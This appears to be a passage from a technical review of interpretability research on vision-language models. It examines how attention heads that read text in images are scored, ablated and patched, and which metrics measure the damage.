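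The test also differs from ordinary reading because the words are large, each is a single token, and the model writes only one of them. A high score therefore does not show that a head could follow a line of print from one word to the next. The results for the Qwen models also depended on placing the words over photographs. On plain white backgrounds, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 5% and Qwen3-VL-2B's from 89% to 7%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a model from another family, fell only from 80% to 75%. The Qwen models cannot have a general problem with plain pages, because Qwen3-VL-2B made very few errors on the document text that Huangfu and colleagues gave it. The cause seems to be something about a single large word on an empty background, but Feucht and colleagues do not explain it.

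### Measuring attention from the question

Li and colleagues needed a score that would also work for photographs, so they adapted the query-focused score of Zhang and colleagues, which measures attention from the question to the evidence. For images, the evidence is the visual tokens of the picture that contains the answer.

One needle is the sentence "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", and the question asks what the beacon is. In the rendered-text version of the task, the sentence appears as an image among many other passages and pictures. A head scores well if it attends strongly from the words of the question to that image.

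Some heads attend to certain positions or kinds of content whatever the question is. To remove this habit, Li and colleagues run each example a second time with the question replaced by "N/A" and subtract the result:

calibrated score = attention to the evidence with the real question − attention to the evidence with "N/A"

For example:

| Head | Real question | "N/A" | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
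| First | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The first head attends more to the evidence, but almost regardless of the question. The second ranks higher after calibration because its attention depends on what the user asked. A head's score is negative if it attends more to the evidence without a real question than with one.

The wording of the empty question hardly matters. In an image-retrieval test on Qwen3-VL-8B, at least 57 of the 58 selected heads stayed the same with each of four alternative wordings, including a meaningless string of words from the radio alphabet. The choice of examples matters slightly more. For each task and context length, the researchers used 20 examples with the needle at six depths, making 120 runs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 5% of heads from separate sets of 20 examples overlapped by about 95% for rendered text and 85% for retrieving pictures.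 Most of the heads that dropped out were just below the cut-off.

The method needs only a labelled stretch of input, so it can also be applied to material without characters to draw boxes around. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, applied it to videos in which a six-digit number was either spoken or shown on screen for one second. They labelled the audio or video tokens from that interval as the evidence and asked the model for the number.

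The score is less suitable for transcription. It measures attention while the model processes the question, before it writes the first character, so it favours heads that find the relevant passage. It cannot show whether a head's attention then moves from one character to the next. If the instruction is to transcribe everything in an image, all the text counts as evidence, and the calibrated score would measure little more than whether the instruction makes a head attend to text in general.

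### What each score can miss

Suppose the model is about to write "bike", and five invented heads behave as follows:

| Head | Attention | Effect of its output | Hit? | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on the word | Favours "bike" | Yes | High |
| B | 0.5 on the first token, 0.4 on the word | Favours "bike" | No | High |
| C | 0.7 on the word | None that later layers use | Yes | Low |
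| D | 0.7 on the word | Passes on letter shapes, which later layers turn into "bike" | Yes | Low |
| E | 0.8 on its own position | Repeats "bike", which earlier heads have already added there | No | High |

Counting only the strongest attention often misses heads like head B. Many heads direct much of their attention to an uninformative token, often the first one in the input, which researchers call an attention sink. A head that does this at every step gets an OCR score of zero, even if it takes most of its useful content from the right patch. A head can also score zero when a large letter covers several patches and each patch receives less attention than some other position, even if together they receive more. Adding up the attention on all the evidence patches, as Li and colleagues do for the question, would count head B's 0.4.

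Baek and colleagues found some evidence that sinks impair reading. In the four heads with the highest OCR scores, they took an amount equal to 40% of the sink's attention and added it to the other positions, in proportion to the attention those positions already had. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 76.3 to 76.6 and InternVL2-8B's from 39.1 to 40.0. The gains are small and come from heads that had scored well despite the sink. It remains unknown how many useful heads the hit rule misses because of sinks.

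Both methods give the same result for heads C and D, although the model needs D and could do without C. Attention shows that both heads look at the word, and the logit lens shows that their output is not yet a word, but neither method shows whether a later layer uses that output. When MinerU2.5 wrote "Forbidden" in a table, one real head directed half of its attention within the image to the correct patches, but Huangfu and colleagues found that removing that head alone left the table unchanged. The head may have been redundant rather than useless, since removing it together with the other top heads did change the word.

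Head E shows the opposite weakness. Earlier heads may already have added "bike" to the residual stream at the current position. A later head that attends to this position and copies "bike" from it gets a high logit-lens score without reading anything from the image, though it may still help produce the model's answer.

A combined score could remove some of these errors. The contribution score of Gema and colleagues does not require the needle to be text, so one could compare what a head contributes from the evidence patches with what it contributes from elsewhere. This would credit heads A and B and reject E, whose contribution comes from the wrong place. It would still miss D, because the score measures only a head's direct effect on the final output. Finding heads like D requires intervening on the head and recomputing the later layers.

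### Different scores point to different layers

Given these blind spots, the methods should favour different parts of the decoder, and the published results do differ:

| Score | Model | Where the high-scoring heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, single characters (Baek and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Spread out, including layers 2, 3, 14, 17 and 19 |
| Hits, transcription (Huangfu and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-2B | On average around layers 17 to 19 of 28 |
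| Logit lens (Feucht and colleagues) | Four models from three families | Late layers |
| Attention from the question (Wang and colleagues) | Models that also take audio and video | Middle and later-middle layers |

The first row comes from a test in which the passkey was a single letter or digit. Two of the heads that scored highest for both "1" and "i" were in layers 2 and 3, where the logit lens would be unlikely to find them. The averages in the second row weight each layer by its heads' scores, so a few early heads can go unnoticed among many later ones. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) used a different attention measure and also found their most selective heads in the middle layers (17 to 24 of the 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B). Their measure compared attention on text with attention on the background.

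The studies used different models and tasks, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for these differences. Context length can also affect which heads are selected. Li and colleagues selected heads for retrieving pictures in Qwen3-VL-32B at two input lengths. The heads selected only at 8,000 tokens were in layer 33 on average, and those selected only at 128,000 tokens were in layer 52 on average. The selection changed less for rendered text. Across six models, 76% of the rendered-text heads selected at the shorter length were still selected at the longer one, compared with 60% for pictures.

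Two scoring rules can rank the same heads quite differently, even on the same model and task. Bayram compared two attention-based scores on text in OLMo-2-7B and found a rank correlation of only 0.54.

The concentration in late layers in the logit-lens results could be partly an artefact, because the method reads every output as if no further layers followed, an assumption that is most accurate near the end of the network. The same objection applies to Gema and colleagues' contribution score, which also favoured late layers in several text-only models. When they used a tuned lens to correct for the missing layers in Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were still in late layers. They also ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by activation patching, which lets later layers respond to the change, and the top ten in each model were again in the upper layers. But only two of those ten heads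 in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by contribution score.

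## Removing the heads to test whether reading fails

A high OCR score makes a head a candidate, and ablation tests whether the model needs it to read text. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the test's design and on what happens when researchers remove other heads instead.

### Designing the test

| Study | Heads removed | Replacement | Where | Heads removed for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
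| Huangfu and colleagues | 20 | Zero | Answer only | Random, same number in each layer |
| Li and colleagues | Top 5% | Zero | Prompt and answer | Random, matched by layer in one test |
| Feucht and colleagues | Top 10% | Mean | All positions | Random, from late layers |
| Steinberg and Gal | 93 | Zero | Prompt and answer | Random |

Zero ablation is usually harsher than mean ablation. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers looked for a small part of a model that could do a task alone, and they had to keep more components to preserve good performance when they used zero ablation.

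The timing of the removal determines which step it tests. If researchers remove heads only at the answer positions, everything the model computed from the prompt stays intact, so any failure must come from what happens while the model writes the answer. Removing heads during the prompt as well disrupts any searching the model does while it processes the question. Li and colleagues tried both and found much more damage when they included the prompt. Their task was finding one item in a very long input, so it makes sense that part of the work happens before the answer begins. Transcription requires a new lookup for every token, and removing heads at the answer positions alone is enough to test those lookups.

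The pages used for the test should differ from the pages used to choose the heads, because the choice may favour heads that happened to matter on those pages. Huangfu and colleagues therefore ran this test on the 80 samples per task that they had held back.

The choice of comparison heads matters just as much, because layers differ in importance and high-scoring heads cluster in certain layers. If the tested set has six heads in layer 18, a layer-matched control removes six random heads from that layer. Huangfu and colleagues drew five such control sets for each test and excluded the top 20 heads from them.

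One experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the matching can change. They tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B could find a picture hidden in a long input, and removed 58 heads each time:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Random | 35.7% |
| Random, matched by layer | 22.8% |
| Picture-retrieval heads | 0.0% |

Removing the retrieval heads did the most damage in both comparisons. But the gap between removing them and removing random heads shrank from 35.7 to 22.8 points when the random heads came from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

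### Measuring the damage

For running text, Huangfu and colleagues use normalised edit distance (NED). It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's output into the reference, then divides by the length of the longer of the two:

NED = edits / max(length of output, length of reference, 1)

A perfect transcription scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Suppose a receipt shows "Total 48.50", which has 11 characters including the space:

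| Output | Edits | NED |
|---|---|---|
| Total 48.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total 43.50 | 1 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Total | 6 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| Total Total Total 48.50 | 12 | 12/23 = 0.52 |

The wrong digit would matter most to an accountant, but it raises the NED far less than a harmless repetition does. An average NED also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A value of 0.07 could mean a few wrong characters in every sample, or perfect transcriptions of most samples and complete failure on a few.

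For tables, the measure is tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS), introduced in *Image-based table recognition* (Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes, 2019). TEDS treats a table's HTML as a tree in which the table contains a header and a body, which contain rows, which contain cells. Inserting or deleting any of these nodes adds 1 to the edit distance. Replacing a cell's text adds between 0 and 1, depending on how much the two texts differ.

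TEDS = 1 − (cost of edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

A table with one header row and one body row, each with two cells, has a tree of nine nodes: the table, the header, the body, two rows and four cells. If the model reproduces the table perfectly, TEDS is 1. If it misreads "48.50" as "43.50", the edit distance is 0.2 and TEDS is 1 − 0.2/9 = 0.98. If it leaves out the body row, three nodes are missing and TEDS is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67.

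Formulas need a different approach because several LaTeX strings can produce the same formula, such as "x^2" and "x^{2}". Character detection matching (CDM), introduced in *Image Over Text* (2024), therefore renders both strings as images and matches the characters in them. *MORE* (2026), a benchmark for document transcription, gives the score for one formula as

CDM = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of matched characters, FP the number of unmatched characters in the model's formula and FN the number of unmatched characters in the reference. If the model writes x³ + y = 1 for x² + y = 1, five of the six characters match and one on each side does not, so CDM is 10/12 = 0.83. Damage therefore means a rise in NED but a fall in TEDS or CDM.

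### Answering questions about documents

Baek and colleagues masked heads in two general models while the models answered questions. In DocVQA and its multi-page version, MP-DocVQA, the answers are in images of documents. In Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the model gets the evidence as text, along with up to five irrelevant passages. The scores below are F1 with 20 heads masked. The last column shows the average over five random selections of heads.

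| Model | Task | OCR heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DocVQA | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MP-DocVQA | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Natural Questions | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HotpotQA | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | DocVQA | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | MP-DocVQA | 20.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
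| InternVL2-8B | Natural Questions | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | HotpotQA | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

Without its OCR heads, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 76.3 to 59.7 on DocVQA and from 69.1 to 47.7 on MP-DocVQA. Removing its retrieval heads lowered its scores less on these benchmarks but much more on the two text tasks. Masking random heads never lowered either model's score by more than 2.3 points.

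InternVL2-8B does not show the reversal on Natural Questions, where it scored 58.3 intact and 58.9 without its retrieval heads. On HotpotQA, it did depend on those heads.

Masking the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B also lowered the DocVQA score by 9.2 points, compared with 1.2 for random heads. So the two groups of heads in that model do not separate cleanly into one for images and one for text. The comparison with random heads is weaker than it could be, because Baek and colleagues do not report matching them by layer.

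They also tried the opposite intervention, strengthening the heads' attention to content by redistributing 40% of the sink's share. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the sink, 0.4 on the right word and 0.1 elsewhere, the procedure redistributes 0.2. The word gets four fifths of that, which raises its weight to 0.56.

If OCR heads help a model read, adjusting them should improve its answers, and it did, slightly. On MP-DocVQA, adjusting the top four OCR heads raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 69.1 to 69.7 and InternVL2-8B's from 35.0 to 35.8, similar to the small gains on DocVQA. Adjusting the top four retrieval heads changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.3 points. The gains are consistent but all below one point, and the experiment did not include random heads, so the ablations are much stronger evidence.

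### Transcribing text, tables and formulas

A question about a document tests whether the model can find and read one answer. Huangfu and colleagues tested continuous transcription in three OCR models, removing the top 20 heads for each kind of content:

| Model | Content and measure | Intact | Top 20 removed | Random 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | Text, NED | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.086 |
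| MinerU2.5 | Text, NED | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Text, NED | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| GLM-OCR | Tables, TEDS | 0.964 | 0.061 | 0.932 |
| MinerU2.5 | Tables, TEDS | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Tables, TEDS | 0.978 | 0.111 | 0.950 |
| GLM-OCR | Formulas, CDM | 0.978 | 0.132 | 0.962 |
| MinerU2.5 | Formulas, CDM | 0.982 | 0.528 | 0.983 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Formulas, CDM | 0.948 | 0.286 | 0.925 |

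Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers in all nine cases, and usually far more. This is the strongest evidence that a small set of heads matters for transcription, because the test used new pages, controlled for layer and covered three separately built models.

Removing the heads damaged the structure of tables as well as the text in the cells. If a model kept the structure of a table with c columns but got every cell wrong, TEDS would still be at least 1/(1 + c), because the row nodes would be correct. With five columns that is 0.17. GLM-OCR's average was 0.061, so the structure must usually have failed too, unless the tables were unusually wide. Yet the researchers had chosen these heads only for following the visible text, not the markup. The model may need the same heads to locate the end of a cell or row. Or a few bad cells may lead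 to errors in the rest of the table, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

MinerU2.5's text transcription was an exception to these large effects. Removing its top 20 text heads raised its NED only from 0.027 to 0.070, so it still transcribed most of the text correctly. Removing its top 20 formula heads lowered its formula score by almost half, even though 16 of those heads were also in the top 20 for both text and tables. One possible reason is that the next word in a sentence is often easier to guess from what comes before it than the next symbol in a formula. Another is that MinerU2.5 has other heads that can take over for text. Huangfu and colleagues do not test either explanation.

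One test removed the heads chosen for one kind of content to see whether they mattered for the others. In PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, removing the heads for text, tables or formulas did large damage in nearly every combination of heads and task. The effects were also strong and fairly even in GLM-OCR. In MinerU2.5 they were uneven, especially when the model had to transcribe text. Some transfer is unavoidable because the three lists of heads overlap so much. But MinerU2.5's lists overlap the most, so differences between them are unlikely to be the main reason for its uneven results. More likely, some tasks tolerate the loss of the same heads better than others.

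### Removing one head and removing many

The head mentioned earlier, which MinerU2.5 didn't need in order to write "Forbidden", is L16H03 (head 3 in layer 16). It also attended to the right patches in other material, giving them 35.8% of its attention within the image for "eleven" in a text passage and 75.6% for "α" in a formula. When Huangfu and colleagues removed this head alone, the text and the formula changed only in spacing or notation.

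Removing all 20 top heads did change the content. "Eleven" became "twelve", and the answer option after it disappeared. "Forbidden" became "Allowed", and the model rewrote the formula. The wrong words are plausible, much like the fluent but made-up answers text-only models gave without their retrieval heads. The model could apparently still predict what kind of word belonged there, but had lost access to the word on the page. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there is only one example of each kind.

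The damage can also rise abruptly with the number of heads. Huangfu and colleagues removed different numbers of text heads from the general model Qwen3-VL-2B, before any OCR tuning:

| Top text heads removed | NED |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.409 |

Removing 20 layer-matched random heads gave an average NED of 0.020. A test that stopped at ten heads would have found almost no effect. Baek and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 73.9 on DocVQA without its top ten OCR heads and 74.2 without ten random ones; a clear difference appeared only when 20 heads were removed. In InternVL2-8B the score fell more steadily, to 36.6 with 5 heads masked, 30.0 with 10 and 24.2 with 20.

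The likely explanation is redundancy. A weak effect from removing 20 heads, as with MinerU2.5 on text, could therefore mean that the researchers removed too few. Finding out would require removing more heads.

Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated the 10% of heads with the highest logit-lens scores in each of four models, which is about 115 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. All four models lost the ability to transcribe the word. Removing the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

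This result is less surprising than the transcription results, because Feucht and colleagues chose the heads that most directly push the model towards the correct word. Some of these heads, like head E in the earlier example, may only repeat a word that earlier heads have already read, and removing them would still make the answer worse. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on these heads to output the word, but not that all of them read it from the image.

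Removing more heads that attend to text is not enough to make reading fail. Steinberg and Gal zeroed the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text than to the background. Accuracy at reading text fell by only 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 points when 93 random heads were zeroed. Their selection rule may include many heads that attend to text but aren't needed to read it, and miss others that are needed. Selecting heads that track each character as the model writes it seems to find the important heads more efficiently, although the studies also differ in model and task.

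### When the whole model gets worse

Reading will also fail if removing the heads stops the model from working altogether. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about long documents, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They removed every head that ranked in the top 5% for at least one of four retrieval tasks: finding text, text rendered as an image, a picture inside a larger one, or an identical picture.

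| Benchmark | Intact | Retrieval heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

Removing random heads lowered scores by 16.0 and 18.6 points. That is about 38% and 30% of the drop from removing the retrieval heads, so a large part of that drop does not depend on which heads the researchers chose. The share might be higher with layer-matched heads, since removing those did more harm than removing ordinary random heads in the picture test.

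The form of the errors is another warning sign. On MMLongBench-Doc, Li and colleagues removed different shares of the heads for retrieving pictures and counted the answers in which the model repeated itself:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 23.3% | 1.0% |
| Top 5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 10% | 3.3% | 28.4% |

When asked about the second rung of the "ladder of causation", one model with heads removed kept repeating that the second rung was "Rung 2". This is a failure of text generation and shows little about whether the model could find the evidence. Li and colleagues settled on 5% partly for this reason.

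They also ran a more precise test that blocked only the 58 heads' attention from the question and the answer to the evidence. Accuracy at finding text fell from 100% to 20.6%, and accuracy at finding pictures fell from 55% to zero. General damage is a much less likely explanation here than when the heads are removed completely, because they could still read from everything else. However, the method requires knowing exactly where the evidence is, which is easy in an artificial test but harder in a real document.

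Testing other abilities can also help show whether removing heads has simply broken the model. After Feucht and colleagues ablated the top OCR heads in Qwen3-VL-2B, the model answered yes/no and number questions about photographs as well as before. In Steinberg and Gal's experiment, removing the text-selective heads improved counting by 5.0 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 6.8. Neither result is what one would expect from a broken model. Huangfu and colleagues also tested whether their models could still recognise objects, which concerns the other functions of these heads.

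A set of components can beat a random control and still have little to do with the particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six text tasks in five language models and measured

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The researchers matched the random components to the circuit in number and type. Most circuits passed this test. But when they removed the circuit for a different task, accuracy fell by almost as much. The two drops differed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points with one method for finding circuits, and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models needed for nearly everything.

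Sets of OCR heads contain no MLP blocks, so they may be more specific than those circuits. Still, the finding means that even if removing a set of heads harms reading more than removing random heads does, the set may not be specific to reading. The better comparison is with heads that matter for another task, as in Baek and colleagues' experiment with retrieval heads.

Random controls can also be noisy. In the untuned Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the top 20 table heads lowered TEDS by 0.280. Huangfu and colleagues also removed two batches of five layer-matched random sets of heads. One batch lowered TEDS by 0.227 on average and the other by 0.283, slightly more than the selected heads did. The test had only 35 usable tables. For this model and task, the ablation gives no good evidence that the selected heads matter more than others in the same layers.

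### How much damage comes from the replacement

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, even if that is a row of zeros. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can do damage. Suppose a researcher takes a head that passes on "bike" and replaces its output with the output from a picture of the word "tree". The model loses the information that the word was "bike" (deletion) and receives false information that the word is "tree" (spoofing), but only the damage from deletion shows what the head contributed.

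Zeros and averages do not name a particular wrong word, but later layers may still respond to them in misleading ways. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output for input x, and M(x; a) is its output when the component always adds a. L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over inputs. Because a* is the same for every input, it contains no information about the current input. If replacing the component's output with zeros or an average does more damage than replacing it with a*, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

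One test replaced the output of single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2-small, a text-only model, with zeros, with the component's average output, or with the constant that did the least damage. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the average output. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zero ablation came from using zeros as the replacement.

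The proportions could be quite different for 20 heads in a vision-language model, and none of the studies of reading used this method. Layer-matched controls address part of the problem, because zeroing random heads causes spoofing too, but they cannot remove it completely. Zeroing a head changes almost nothing if its output is already close to zero while the model reads. If OCR heads add larger vectors during reading than the random heads do, zeroing them may cause more spoofing.

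This makes the size of a drop hard to interpret. GLM-OCR's fall in TEDS from 0.964 to 0.061 does not mean that 20 heads carry more than 90% of the information needed to read a table. The number of heads needed to stop a model reading also can't be compared between the two studies, because Huangfu and colleagues used zeros at the answer positions, while Feucht and colleagues used averages everywhere. Feucht and colleagues also averaged each head's output over all token positions, so the replacement may be very different from what the head normally adds just before an answer.

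### Necessary heads may not be enough

Even a perfect ablation would show only that the heads are necessary for reading. To show that they are sufficient, researchers would have to keep them and remove other components, as in the faithfulness tests for circuits described earlier. The ablations of OCR heads leave the vision encoder, the MLPs and hundreds of other heads in place, and any of these could contribute to reading.

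Ablating a head also removes everything it contributes, so the transcription could fail in the same way whether the head carried the next character's identity, its position on the page, or some other signal that later layers need to keep reading.

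## Swapping one character to see what the heads carry

Patching can help separate these possibilities because it changes what a head passes on without removing the head. The method needs two inputs that lead to different answers. In text, a researcher can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", but there is no equally obvious swap for a photograph.

### From noise to matched pictures

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, used noise instead. They asked BLIP, an early vision-language model, about the colours of things in photographs, and added noise to all 577 vectors representing the image patches. They then restored internal vectors from the noise-free run, one at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Restoring a vector made much difference only in the last few layers.

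In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapped words in text-only models and found that noise can give misleading results. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. In a task about names, noise made one head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms by producing vectors unlike any it normally handles.

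Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, therefore replaced noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. In BLIP, patching with these pairs showed that MLPs in the middle layers mattered, while patching with noise identified only those in the last layers. The results were similar when they used an image generator to repaint part of a photograph. Some researchers still use noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adds enough to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.

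Photographs of two kinds of animal also differ in posture, lighting and background, so a patch may transfer more than the kind of animal. Two images of printed text can match much more closely, because an experimenter can change one character and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

### Replacing one glyph

Huangfu and colleagues did this with the general model Qwen2-VL-2B. The two images in each pair differ in a single glyph (the printed shape of a character), which stays in the same place. They kept a pair only if it met five conditions:

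1. The model reads the glyph correctly in both images.
2. It writes exactly the same tokens before it reaches the glyph, so the preceding text cannot explain any difference.
3. Both versions of the glyph are single tokens, so one logit stands for each.
4. Without a patch, the model's top prediction for the next token is correct for both images.
5. The two images have at least one evidence patch in common for the glyph.

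This left 184 pairs for text, 105 for tables and 128 for formulas. The researchers patched the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both OCR and copying in text-only tasks. There were 13 such heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas.

Call the image that the model is transcribing A and the other one B. Let E be the set of evidence patches for the glyph. At the step where the model is about to write the glyph, each selected head's normal output is replaced with

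õ = Σ aⱼᴬ vⱼᴬ W_O (over j outside E) + Σ aⱼᴬ vⱼᴮ W_O (over j in E)

All attention weights come from image A, as do the values everywhere except at the glyph. Only the values at the glyph come from B. Subtracting the head's normal output shows what the patch changes:

õ − oᴬ = Σ aⱼᴬ (vⱼᴮ − vⱼᴬ) W_O (over j in E)

The change therefore depends on how much the head attends to the glyph and how much the values there differ between the two images.

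The researchers insert these outputs into all the selected heads at once and let the rest of the model run normally on image A. They then measure how much the patch shifts the contrast logit(B's character) − logit(A's character), repeat the test with the images swapped, and average the two shifts.

In one example, image A reads "Sample 007 Score = 3" and image B has an 8 in place of the 3. Without the patch, logit(8) − logit(3) is −11.875, which makes "3" about 140,000 times as probable as "8". With the patch, the difference is −6.750, a shift of +5.125, and "3" is about 850 times as probable. The same patch on random heads from the same layers shifted the difference by an average of +0.438.

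Huangfu and colleagues chose this example because its effect was close to the median for text. The average shifts over all pairs were:

| Content | Selected heads, at the glyph | Random heads, at the glyph | Selected heads, elsewhere in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.476 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| Tables | 2.425 | 0.812 | −0.003 |
| Formulas | 2.498 | 0.168 | −0.003 |

The results for random heads are averages over 20 sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Every pair shifted towards the other image's character, in both directions. Because the attention weights in the patched outputs are fixed, patching shows, as ablation could not, that the shift comes from the content at the glyph and not from a change in where these heads attend.

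### How much the controls add

The near-zero result in the last column would probably have appeared in any case, so it is weak evidence for Huangfu and colleagues' conclusion that the heads pass on only the content of the right place. Both factors in the formula are small away from the glyph. The values barely differ there because the two images are almost identical, and the attention weights are small because the researchers had selected heads whose strongest attention often falls on the current character. With invented numbers, an attention weight of 0.4 and a value difference of 10 at the glyph give a change of 4, while a weight of 0.002 and a difference of 0.5 elsewhere give 0.001.

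The choice of positions makes a null result even more likely, because Huangfu and colleagues used the visual tokens farthest from the glyph in the input sequence. Tokens that come before the glyph cannot attend to it in the decoder, so their values can differ only if the vision encoder has spread information about the glyph across the image. They acknowledge that they matched the number of positions, but not the attention or the size of the value difference.

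The control rules out that these heads picked up the glyph's identity from the distant positions tested. A stricter control would also change a second character elsewhere on the page, so that the values there differ as much as they do at the glyph, and give both places the same attention. If the heads then passed on the second character too, their selectivity would come entirely from where they attend.

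An experiment by Feucht and colleagues suggests this would happen. When they forced the top OCR heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers" instead of the word in the image. This single example comes from another model, but it suggests that such heads pass on whatever they attend to.

The comparison with random heads has a similar weakness. Most heads attend little to the current character, so changing the values there has little effect on their output. The comparison therefore shows that the selected heads carry more of the glyph's content in total, but not that they carry more for the same amount of attention.

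### What the logit difference can hide

The contrast can rise because the new character gains or because the old one loses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this ambiguity and recommend checking the individual logits as well. Suppose the logits start at 20 for "3" and 8 for "8":

| Effect of the patch | Logit of "3" | Logit of "8" | Contrast |
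|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Adds support for "8" | 20 | 13 | −7 |
| Removes support for "3" | 15 | 8 | −7 |

The last two patches produce the same shift of +5, but only one passes on an "8". Averaging the two directions does not distinguish these patches, because removing support for the original character counts as a positive shift in both. The controls do not distinguish them either, because neither control removes much information about the original character.

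Patching in values from a third image could separate the two effects. If that image showed a 5, the patch would remove the support for "3" without adding any for "8". Any extra shift from the image with the 8 would then be specific to that digit. At least part of the measured shift is probably specific to the 8, since the values come from a correctly read 8, but how much cannot be determined from the average shifts.

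The patch also cannot show whether the values already encode the digit's identity or only its shape, which later layers then recognize as a digit, because either would move the output towards "8".

### Why the model still writes the original character

The patch did not change the model's next token in any of the pairs, and it never made the other image's character score higher than the original. In the example, the shift of 5.125 is 43% of what the two characters would need to tie. If "8" leads "3" on image B by as much as "3" leads "8" on image A, the shift covers only about a fifth of the gap between the two normal outputs. Huangfu and colleagues therefore do not regard these heads as sufficient to produce the copied token.

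The result also shows that, for these characters, the model did not need the correct content from the selected heads. It still wrote "3" rather than "8" when those heads supplied content from an 8.

This seems hard to reconcile with the ablation result, in which zeroing the top 20 text heads in the same model raised the average NED from 0.080 to 0.415. But ablation removes everything the heads add throughout the answer, and one error can lead to others, while the patch changes one character at one step. The heads may also help the model keep its place on the page, and ablation, unlike the patch, would disrupt this.

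Some of the missing signal probably comes from other heads. For text, 7 of the top 20 OCR heads and over 300 lower-ranked heads were not patched, so they still read the original character. With so many heads, even weak effects could matter. Patching the 13 random heads shifted the text contrast by 0.658, or about 0.05 per head. If all 323 unpatched heads had that effect and the effects simply added up, they would contribute about 16, more than three times as much as the selected heads. The real total could be very different, because heads interact and the random sets came only from certain layers.

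Steinberg and Gal provide some further evidence that a small set of heads does not carry all the text information. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing a few text-related directions from the residual stream lowered reading accuracy by up to 69.6 points, far more than zeroing the 93 text-selective heads did. But removing directions affects every position, including the visual tokens, so it also removes content that the selected heads would have read. The comparison therefore cannot show how much text information bypasses those heads.

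The model could also get the original character indirectly. Huangfu and colleagues patched only the step that writes the glyph, so every earlier position kept what it had computed from image A. Later visual tokens and the words of the instruction may already have picked up information about the "3", which the model can read from them. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found a similar indirect route. When it blocked generated tokens from attending to the image, the model still reached an F1 score of 0.4, because the tokens of the user's request had collected information about the image. When those tokens could not read the image, the model failed completely. However, they seem to hold a general description of the picture, which might not include one digit on a page.

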